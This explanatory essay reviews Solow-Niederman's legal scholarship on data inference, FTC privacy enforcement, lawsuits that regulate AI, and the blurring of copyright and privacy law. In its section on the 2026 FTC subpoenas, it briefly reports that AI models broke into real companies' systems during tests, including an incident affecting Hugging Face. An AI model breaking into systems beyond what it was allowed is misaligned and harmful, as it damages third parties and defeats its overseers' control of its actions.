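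On the third side, between the processor and the individual, a law built on consent does little to protect the individual, because the two may never deal with each other. Some states offer better protection. California counts inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, even if that person is not a customer. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private buyers nationwide. Illinois's fairly conventional consent rule thus produced a better result than the anti-hacking statute has.

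Solow-Niederman proposed that regulators look at what gives processors their power. Drawing inferences from huge datasets takes a lot of computing power, so the draft suggested extra scrutiny of mergers that increase a company's supply of it. She drew on the work of Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC and had argued for similar changes in competition law. This might restrain the largest companies, but it would have missed Clearview, a start-up that built its tool without a big merger. Companies can also rent computing power without acquiring another company.

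Ohm compares the triangle with the work of the law professor Salomé Viljoen, whose *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* argues that the point of data production in a digital economy is to put people into "population-based relations with one another". Her theory fits the registry customers whose purchases expose other shoppers well. Solow-Niederman is more interested in relationships between organisations, which give a regulator someone to act against. But one company can occupy two corners of the triangle. Target collected the purchases and drew the inferences itself, so there was no transfer for a regulator to block.

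### When an inference is harmful

Ohm admired the article but thought it left the hardest question for later. Solow-Niederman says that inference can be a harm but acknowledges that it can also be science. A hospital looking for early signs of disease may use much the same methods as a company trying to identify pregnant shoppers. Ohm had himself considered regulating harmful inferences a decade earlier and found it hard to identify the "thin line between intellectual exploration and harm production".

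Even a single use can be hard to classify. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released an app that scanned Twitter posts for signs that the writer might be suicidal and alerted people who followed them. The app was meant to save lives, but critics said it also showed bullies and stalkers who was vulnerable, and the charity withdrew it within days.

Later work gives partial answers. Aggarwal (2024), a law professor at the University of Miami, suggests focusing on harmful uses of data rather than on inferences themselves, because restricting inferences may also sacrifice their future benefits. Under this approach, the hospital could do its research, and a regulator could stop an insurer from using the same prediction to turn people away. The approach works less well if being the subject of a prediction is itself harmful, and Aggarwal accepts that it may suit some sectors better than others.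 *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* offers a narrower test for data brokers, companies that compile and sell files on people. The test is whether someone can find and target a person, such as a victim of domestic abuse, even if every individual record is out of date. It is usable for stalking but offers little guidance on hiring or credit.

The FTC's existing unfairness test could be used to separate harmful inferences from useful ones. The agency can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Solow-Niederman wrote in 2023 that applying this test to location data requires a theory of which injuries count, including injuries from mistaken inferences. She did not supply one, so Ohm's question remains unanswered.

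### Citations in Washington

The article reached federal policymakers quickly. Her George Washington University Law School CV lists three official documents that cite it:

- **August 2022:** the FTC's advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security. It came out about seven weeks before the article's final publication.
- **September 2023:** Woodrow Hartzog's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's privacy and technology subcommittee, at a hearing on AI legislation.
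- **July 2024:** Ryan Calo's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing on privacy and AI.

Calo quoted Solow-Niederman's sentence defining the inference economy, according to GW Law's *Two Faculty Members Quoted During Senate Testimony* (2024). Calo and Hartzog are also privacy scholars. An advance notice asks the public for information before an agency has drafted a rule. The citations show that people advising the government were citing her idea, but not that any senator or commissioner acted differently because of it.

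### The FTC's room for manoeuvre

Even if the FTC accepted her account of inference, it would still have to decide which cases to bring. Congress gave the agency power over "unfair or deceptive" practices across almost the whole economy and deliberately left those words undefined. In *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement*, Solow-Niederman (2023) argued that the agency could lawfully use this power against the harms of commercial surveillance. Whether it would do so depended more on politics and institutions than on the statute's wording.

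The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support without losing public favour. Solow-Niederman applied the idea to enforcement. The law allows the FTC a wide range of actions, but the agency can realistically pursue only a smaller range of them. Four forces widen or narrow this smaller range: social norms, norms inside the agency, the courts and Congress.

To see what the FTC had actually done, she went through the 147 privacy and security complaints that it filed between March 2013 and March 2023. Her counts include:

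| Type of complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Deception only | 86 |
| Of these, false claims to take part in an international privacy programme | 50 |
| Both deception and unfairness | 23 |
| Of these, unfairness claims wholly or partly about data security | 15 |
| Unfairness only | 15 |
| Of these, complaints about sensitive information or intrusion into the home | 10 |

The FTC mostly chose cases it could judge by an outside standard. It can compare a company's conduct with the company's own promise in a deception case, or with accepted industry practice in a data security case, without the commissioners having to agree on what privacy is for.

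Solow-Niederman links this caution to the agency's small budget and its structure. The FTC has five commissioners, with no more than three from any one party, which encourages consensus. She also links it to "KidVid", the FTC's attempt in the late 1970s to regulate advertising of sugary cereals to children, after which Congress cut the agency's funding and powers. She acknowledges that the figures do not prove the cause, since an agency might also bring easy cases because companies break a lot of promises.

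Her best evidence that the range can change is the FTC's 2022 case against Kochava, a data broker. The agency alleged that Kochava sold location data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics, houses of worship and domestic violence shelters. In 2021 it had accused another company, OpenX, of making misleading statements about location data, but it argued that Kochava's sale of the data was unfair in itself. No federal privacy statute specifically protected location data, but journalists, state officials and legislators had been warning about it for years.

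Kochava fought the FTC's lawsuit, and a judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 because the agency had not adequately shown a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC amended its complaint, and in February 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue. Solow-Niederman took the first ruling as a warning that bold cases use up staff and money, and that losing one can set a precedent that blocks later cases.

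She suggested two ways for the FTC to lower the risk. It can combine a conventional accusation with an unusual remedy, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. The agency accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos, then required it to delete any models or algorithms built from the improperly collected data. This applies the triangle well, because the company lost its means of drawing inferences over a broken promise at the point of collection. The FTC can also rely on both public concern and an existing law. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the agency brought unfairness claims against the fertility app Premom, and a claim under a rule on health data breaches. A similar case against another fertility app, Flo, in early 2021 had alleged only deception.

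### The 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

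This fits Solow-Niederman's view that the FTC's powers are flexible. The agency is applying its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices to a problem nobody had in mind when Congress wrote those words. Public concern also came before the agency acted, because AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that summer.

Her count of past cases suggests that any complaint would probably allege deception. The FTC could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what it did. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victim of OpenAI's July incident was another company, Hugging Face. One drawback of relying on deception is that companies may promise less, because publishing detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more to check.

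This is only a partial test so far, because a subpoena gathers evidence and the FTC may never bring a case. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if the agency had done nothing, that could be explained by saying it had too little room to act. Solow-Niederman gives the president a minor role in the essay because Congress designed the FTC to be fairly independent of the White House. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans. That undercut the bipartisan habits she had used to explain the agency's caution, and it is a good reason to add the president to her four forces.

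### From the triangle to a circle

The 2022 triangle is mainly about organisations. In 2026 Solow-Niederman turned to the people who use AI tools in *The Supply Chain is a Circle*, an essay earlier titled *Beyond the Supply Chain: Artificial Intelligence's Demand Side*. Much of AI governance focuses on the supply chain, the sequence of companies and workers that produces a system. She argues that it should also address what happens after release, because "user interactions determine the real-world impact of AI", in a passage quoted by Daniel Solove on his blog TeachPrivacy. In her view, how people use a tool should influence how companies build it and how governments regulate it, which turns the chain into a circle.

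Using privacy as her example, Solow-Niederman separates problems that arise in, out of and via generative AI systems, and argues that each type needs a different policy response. She expects users to bear the harm if those responses don't account for how people use these systems.

This changes who can fill each role in the triangle. Suppose someone pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot and asks whether the friend is depressed. The user collects the data, the AI company's model draws the inference, and the friend knows nothing about it. No platform has broken a promise to the friend, and there is no scraper to sue. Current technology can readily draw this kind of inference. Robin Staab and colleagues found in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could often work out a writer's location, income and sex from ordinary online posts.

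A regulator could still require the AI company to delete such conversations quickly or keep them out of training. Policing the question itself would be much harder, since a worried parent and an abusive partner might ask the same one. Ohm's problem of telling harmful inferences from useful ones then arises in millions of private conversations, where the AI company is often the only organisation that can intervene.

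## Lawsuits as regulation and the blurring of copyright and privacy law, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, novelists, artists, programmers and newspapers had sued generative AI companies, mostly for copyright infringement, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. Solow-Niederman argued in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) that the judges hearing these cases were already regulating AI, and that people concerned with governing it should treat those judges as regulators.

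### Courts as regulators

Following Lessig, Solow-Niederman defines regulation broadly as the constraining effect of an action or policy, whether or not anyone intended it. In this sense a court regulates AI when it decides who may sue, which injuries count and what a losing company must do. In 2023, for example, a federal judge dismissed privacy claims that programmers had brought against GitHub, the owner of an AI coding tool, because they had not identified the private information at stake. The ruling bound only the parties, but other programmers could infer from it that they would probably lose on the same claim.

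Regulating through lawsuits has some advantages. A judge has to look closely at one system and one injury. A lawsuit can reveal information that a company would rather keep private, draw legislators' attention to a problem, and proceed while they are deadlocked.

The same features also have disadvantages. A rule that suits one dispute may work badly elsewhere, and the early disputes were not a representative sample. Lawyers filed near-identical class actions in a few districts, often against companies headquartered there. Precedent also limits what people can complain about. An illustrator worried about losing work has to describe the problem as copying, because copyright law offers a remedy for copying but not for losing work to a machine. A narrow ruling may leave the wider question open, and if the parties settle, the court may never answer it.

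Solow-Niederman concludes that courts and public regulation should complement each other, and that legislators should account for what lawsuits do badly. If they expect most copyright suits to settle, for instance, they could require companies to disclose their training data, so that settlements do not keep the information hidden. She is more guarded about courts than she was in 2018, when she wanted state judges to create a remedy for data breaches.

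The definition is so broad that it is hard to deny that courts regulate AI. Her list of weaknesses is more useful, and one of them soon appeared when Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. AI companies took note of the amount, but the settlement also meant that no appeals court would review the trial judge's ruling on fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

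### How two bodies of law collapse

The 2024 essay mostly treats lawsuits one field of law at a time. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), published in the *Stanford Law Review*, Solow-Niederman looks at what happens between fields. AI companies need data, and both copyright law and privacy law govern it. She argues that the two are losing the boundary between them, which she calls "inter-regime doctrinal collapse". It has three conditions:

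- **Overlap.** Both bodies of law apply to the same thing. A selfie on social media, for example, is a copyrighted photograph and also a record of someone's face.
- **Blurring.** The boundary between them becomes unclear. This can happen because a category such as "public" loses its meaning, because the rules stop guiding what companies do, or because enforcement becomes incoherent. She concentrates on the first two, since most of the lawsuits were still pending.
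- **Irreconcilable purposes.** US copyright law mainly tries to encourage people to create, by giving them property rights that they can sell. Privacy law's main aim is individual control. Copyright's system works best when rights change hands easily, while a person who wants privacy may not want the information to move at all.

Solow-Niederman does not think collapse is always bad. She suggests that the Federal Trade Commission's privacy work may be a useful blend of privacy law and consumer protection. Whether collapse is harmful depends on who takes advantage of the confusion and how.

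She also distinguishes collapse from two more familiar problems, regulatory gaps and regulatory arbitrage. A regulatory gap means too little law, whereas collapse involves too much law covering the same data. Regulatory arbitrage is something a company does, such as moving to a country with laxer rules or redescribing its product so that different rules apply. Collapse is a condition that makes a particular manoeuvre possible, in which a company remains subject to both copyright and privacy law but arranges its affairs to keep their combined burden down.

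Her distinction between an overlap and a gap in the law is the less secure of the two. On her own account, companies can exploit the overlap because US privacy law gives little protection to information that is already public and accepts thin consent for much of the rest, which sounds a lot like a gap. She can answer that calling it a gap in privacy law misses the effect on copyright, because companies choose whichever source of data is easiest to use under the two bodies of law. But a critic could accept all her evidence and still say that the US simply needs a better privacy statute, which is also one of her recommendations.

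The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave the article one of its six 2026 awards for privacy papers useful to policymakers. The law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell in February 2026, found the argument convincing and raised no objections. Jotwell's purpose is to recommend work that its reviewers like, so her praise is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### OpenAI's three positions

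Solow-Niederman's main example is OpenAI, which has described data in three ways.

In January 2024 OpenAI wrote that training on "publicly available internet materials is fair use", and it has said much the same in court. Calling the data public helps OpenAI in both copyright and privacy law, but for different reasons. Publishing an article does not end its copyright, so OpenAI also needs a court to accept its fair use defence. In privacy law, the fact that the data is public may be enough by itself, because American courts tend to assume that people give up their privacy interest in anything they disclose publicly. Even newer state privacy statutes, such as those of California and Colorado, generally exempt publicly available information.

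In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors, the plaintiffs asked for the "English Colang Dataset", which had been used in training GPT-4. In January 2025 OpenAI objected to producing it, partly on the grounds that it was a "proprietary dataset". That month the company also complained publicly that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have improperly used the output of OpenAI's models to build its own.

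Finally, OpenAI cited its users' privacy in fighting two court orders over its logs of ChatGPT conversations. The *New York Times* and other publishers wanted the logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve them, and in November she ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI also published a blog post accusing the *Times* of invading its users' privacy.

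| OpenAI's description | What it was resisting | Data concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Copyright liability for training | Other people's articles, books and web pages |
| Proprietary | A request from authors for evidence | A dataset used to train GPT-4 |
| Private | A request from publishers for evidence | Conversations between users and ChatGPT |

Anthropic also cited its users' privacy when music publishers challenged the confidentiality of its records. By contrast, when people suing Google declined on privacy grounds to list their email addresses, Google replied that they had already given it the addresses when they signed up for its services.

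Solow-Niederman thinks this harms the legal system, though she accepts that it may just be good lawyering. She relies on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that people must be able to understand the rules they live under and see officials apply them consistently. If a company can play down privacy when it collects data but stress it when someone asks for evidence, the public cannot tell which rules will apply. She thinks this does damage even if judges reject the arguments. In another essay from early 2026, *When AI Broke the Law*, she wrote that "something has gone terribly awry", in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes.

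Her claim about damage is the least well supported part of the article. Lawyers have always made aggressive arguments that judges reject, and she offers no evidence that these have made people trust or understand the law less.

### Why privacy costs companies less

Solow-Niederman compares the legal expenses and public anger that AI companies face over copyright and privacy. Both are high for copyright. Besides Anthropic's settlement, she cites OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator, which launched in fall 2025 with a policy that required copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their work to appear in its videos. Film studios and others protested, and within days OpenAI promised them more control.

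Her privacy examples are *Cousart v. OpenAI* and *J.L. v. Alphabet*, two early class actions that accused the companies of violating privacy by scraping the web. The judge in *Cousart* dismissed a complaint of more than 200 pages, criticising its "unnecessary and distracting" content, and the plaintiffs chose not to file another. After a similar dismissal in *J.L.*, the plaintiffs dropped every privacy claim and continued with a single copyright infringement claim.

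These cases make the gap look larger than it is. Anthropic's settlement concerned books downloaded from pirate libraries. The trial judge had already ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, so a company that buys its books may face a much smaller bill. And two rambling complaints are weak evidence of how a focused privacy claim would fare. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, almost as much as Anthropic paid the authors, for collecting scans of people's faces without consent.

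The difference lies largely in what the statutes provide. Texas law sets a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation of its rule on face scans. Copyright law normally allows at least $750 for each registered work infringed, without proof of loss. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If a court counted every one, the minimum award would be about $8.1 billion. No federal statute sets similar damages for scraping someone's old forum posts.

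### Buying data and asking for it

Companies respond to these costs with two tactics, which Solow-Niederman calls "buy" and "ask".

In a "buy", an AI company licenses data from another business. The seller may be a news publisher whose own staff wrote the material, a book publisher, or a platform that hosts its users' posts. Solow-Niederman is most concerned about platforms. Google and OpenAI have both licensed data from Reddit, where a teenager with a newly diagnosed illness might ask strangers for advice in a support forum. Because the teenager posted in public and Reddit's terms allow the deal, privacy law offers little protection. The licence also protects the buyer from a copyright suit and lets it claim to be treating creators fairly, even if Reddit keeps the money.

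Large AI companies and platforms gain most from these deals, because a start-up may not be able to afford them. A rights holder can also refuse to license its material, as happened in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a small company building a legal search tool, asked for a licence to use material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then obtained material derived from Westlaw through a contractor, and Thomson Reuters sued. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

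In an "ask", the company gets permission from its own users through a privacy policy or terms of service. Few people read these documents, which often offer little choice. Solow-Niederman cites a 2025 study of six American chatbot developers, which found that all of them trained on users' conversations by default. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let users opt out to some extent, but most American users of Meta's services could not. The same documents can include a copyright licence. Google's terms, for example, let it use people's content for "developing new technologies and services".

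This tactic favours companies that already have many users. Solow-Niederman compares Meta, which has more than three billion users, with Nvidia, which mostly sells chips to other businesses. Both build AI models and have faced copyright suits, but only Meta can get an enormous supply of personal data by rewriting a policy. In April 2025 it told owners of its smart glasses that they could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored, although they could still delete them one by one.

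Users sometimes get companies to change their terms. Adobe and SoundCloud both did so after artists objected to language that seemed to allow AI training on their work. Those artists were organised and mattered to the companies' business, which is rarely true of people who post about their health on Reddit.

Some of these deals also leave people better off than scraping would. HarperCollins, for instance, asked its authors to opt in to a licensing deal and paid those who did. Solow-Niederman accepts that easier access to data may produce valuable tools, but she objects to how the benefits and burdens are distributed.

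### A presumption against switching positions

Solow-Niederman proposes that judges apply a presumption against a party making incompatible claims at different points in a lawsuit, which the party could overcome by giving a good enough reason. She models the presumption on conflict of laws, the rules for deciding which state's or country's law governs a dispute.

The proposal has to fit with the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which let a party plead as many claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". A company can plead both that it never copied an article and that any copying was fair use. The rule exists because parties often have to file before they have seen the evidence. Judges can't override it with a presumption of their own. But the rule governs only pleadings, so a presumption could still apply to later arguments, including disputes over evidence, where many of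 Solow-Niederman's examples arose.

Courts can already stop some switching through judicial estoppel. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court said that judges typically ask whether a party's new position clearly contradicts its old one, whether a court accepted the old one, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage. OpenAI has not yet persuaded the New York court that its training was fair use, so estoppel probably would not apply to that argument. The main advantage of Solow-Niederman's presumption over existing law is that it could take effect earlier. It could also hold a company to an argument it later loses.

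Even so, the presumption might not apply to much of what OpenAI did. Its three positions concerned different data and can all be true. Trade secret law can protect a collection of public documents if the selection is valuable and secret, and a conversation about someone's depression is private whether or not newspaper articles can legally be used for training. *Tremblay* and the *New York Times* case also began as separate lawsuits, and OpenAI made its accusation against DeepSeek outside court.

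The closest thing to a contradiction is OpenAI's treatment of the conversations. It trains on many of them unless users opt out, but calls them private when a newspaper wants to see them. OpenAI could answer that users agreed to share their chats only with OpenAI. A judge applying the presumption would at least make the company explain this.

Solow-Niederman also suggests that judges weigh the purposes of copyright and privacy law. Her model is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the judge considered what X, formerly Twitter, was trying to protect before deciding which law should prevail. X had sued a company that scraped and sold public posts. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims, because X was in effect trying to control copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. He added that the result might differ if a platform sued to protect its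 users' privacy, since privacy "is not a function of the copyright law".

Judges who weigh the purposes of whole fields of law may be making policy. Solow-Niederman concedes this risk, and also the risk that courts will lock in today's narrow idea of privacy. She replies that the weighing should depend closely on the facts, and that lawyers who expect judges to do it will have to explain what is at stake for people outside the case. She leaves the limits on judges' discretion to future work, so the worry about policymaking remains. Bright Data is a reassuring example partly because the judge was answering a conventional question, whether a federal statute displaced state law.

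### Later rulings on chat logs and fair use

Solow-Niederman finished updating the article in December 2025, when OpenAI was still contesting the order to produce 20 million chat logs. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. The magistrate judge had pointed to the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs. Stein agreed that the magistrate judge had given privacy enough weight, and noted that users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

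Ordinary rules of evidence were therefore enough to defeat OpenAI's privacy argument without a new presumption. But the reference to voluntary disclosure relies on the same reasoning that Solow-Niederman blames for weakening privacy law. The magistrate judge had also refused to let a user join the case, so only OpenAI, which had its own reasons for withholding the logs, defended users' privacy. The publishers later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

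The first appellate ruling on whether AI training is fair use came on September 29, 2026, when the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the court held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors add to court opinions. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, thinks the court was wrong, partly because there are only so many ways to summarise a point of law. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning also threatens chatbot developers.

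That may be too confident. Ross used the material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its tool did not generate text. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The decision is an example of the narrow rulings that Solow-Niederman described in 2024. It also gives her theory little support, since the dispute raised no privacy issue and the judges easily kept to copyright law.

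The *New York Times* case is a better test, but Rijo reports that the judge had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. The US government has backed OpenAI's defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not. If the judge agrees with the foundation, companies will have less reason to buy old articles for training and more reason to buy access to current ones.

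### Stronger privacy law and the limits of consent

Solow-Niederman's more ambitious remedy is to strengthen privacy law, especially at the federal level, so that companies gain less by exploiting its weakness. She doesn't endorse a particular bill, but she favours reforms that rely less on individual control, whose limits she had described in her work on inference, and that stop companies from treating anything public as free to use. She also suggests designing institutions to handle more than one body of law, drawing on legal pluralism, the study of places where several legal systems apply at once. This is more a direction for research than a plan. More immediately, she suggests that artists and chatbot users campaign together, since companies profit from the data of both.

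In Europe, a stronger privacy statute has helped only up to a point. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for each stage of its use of personal data. AI developers have generally relied on their contracts with users or on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require consent. Meta relied on legitimate interests when it began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after giving them a chance to object. Europeans had a choice that most Americans did not, but Meta still got much of the data.

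Newman and Sawicki (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. They argue that AI companies can use their terms and conditions to settle or avoid many legal questions on their own, and even to remove people's right to bring certain claims. This is a form of the private governance that Solow-Niederman warned about in 2020.

In her latest essay, forthcoming in the *Fordham Law Review*, Solow-Niederman finds the same habit in government. If a chatbot on an official website wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply, which leaves no formal decision to appeal. Courts also rarely hold the government to its employees' mistaken advice. Often the only safeguard is a disclaimer that makes users responsible for relying on the answer. She calls this "clickwrap accountability" and considers it far too weak for public services.
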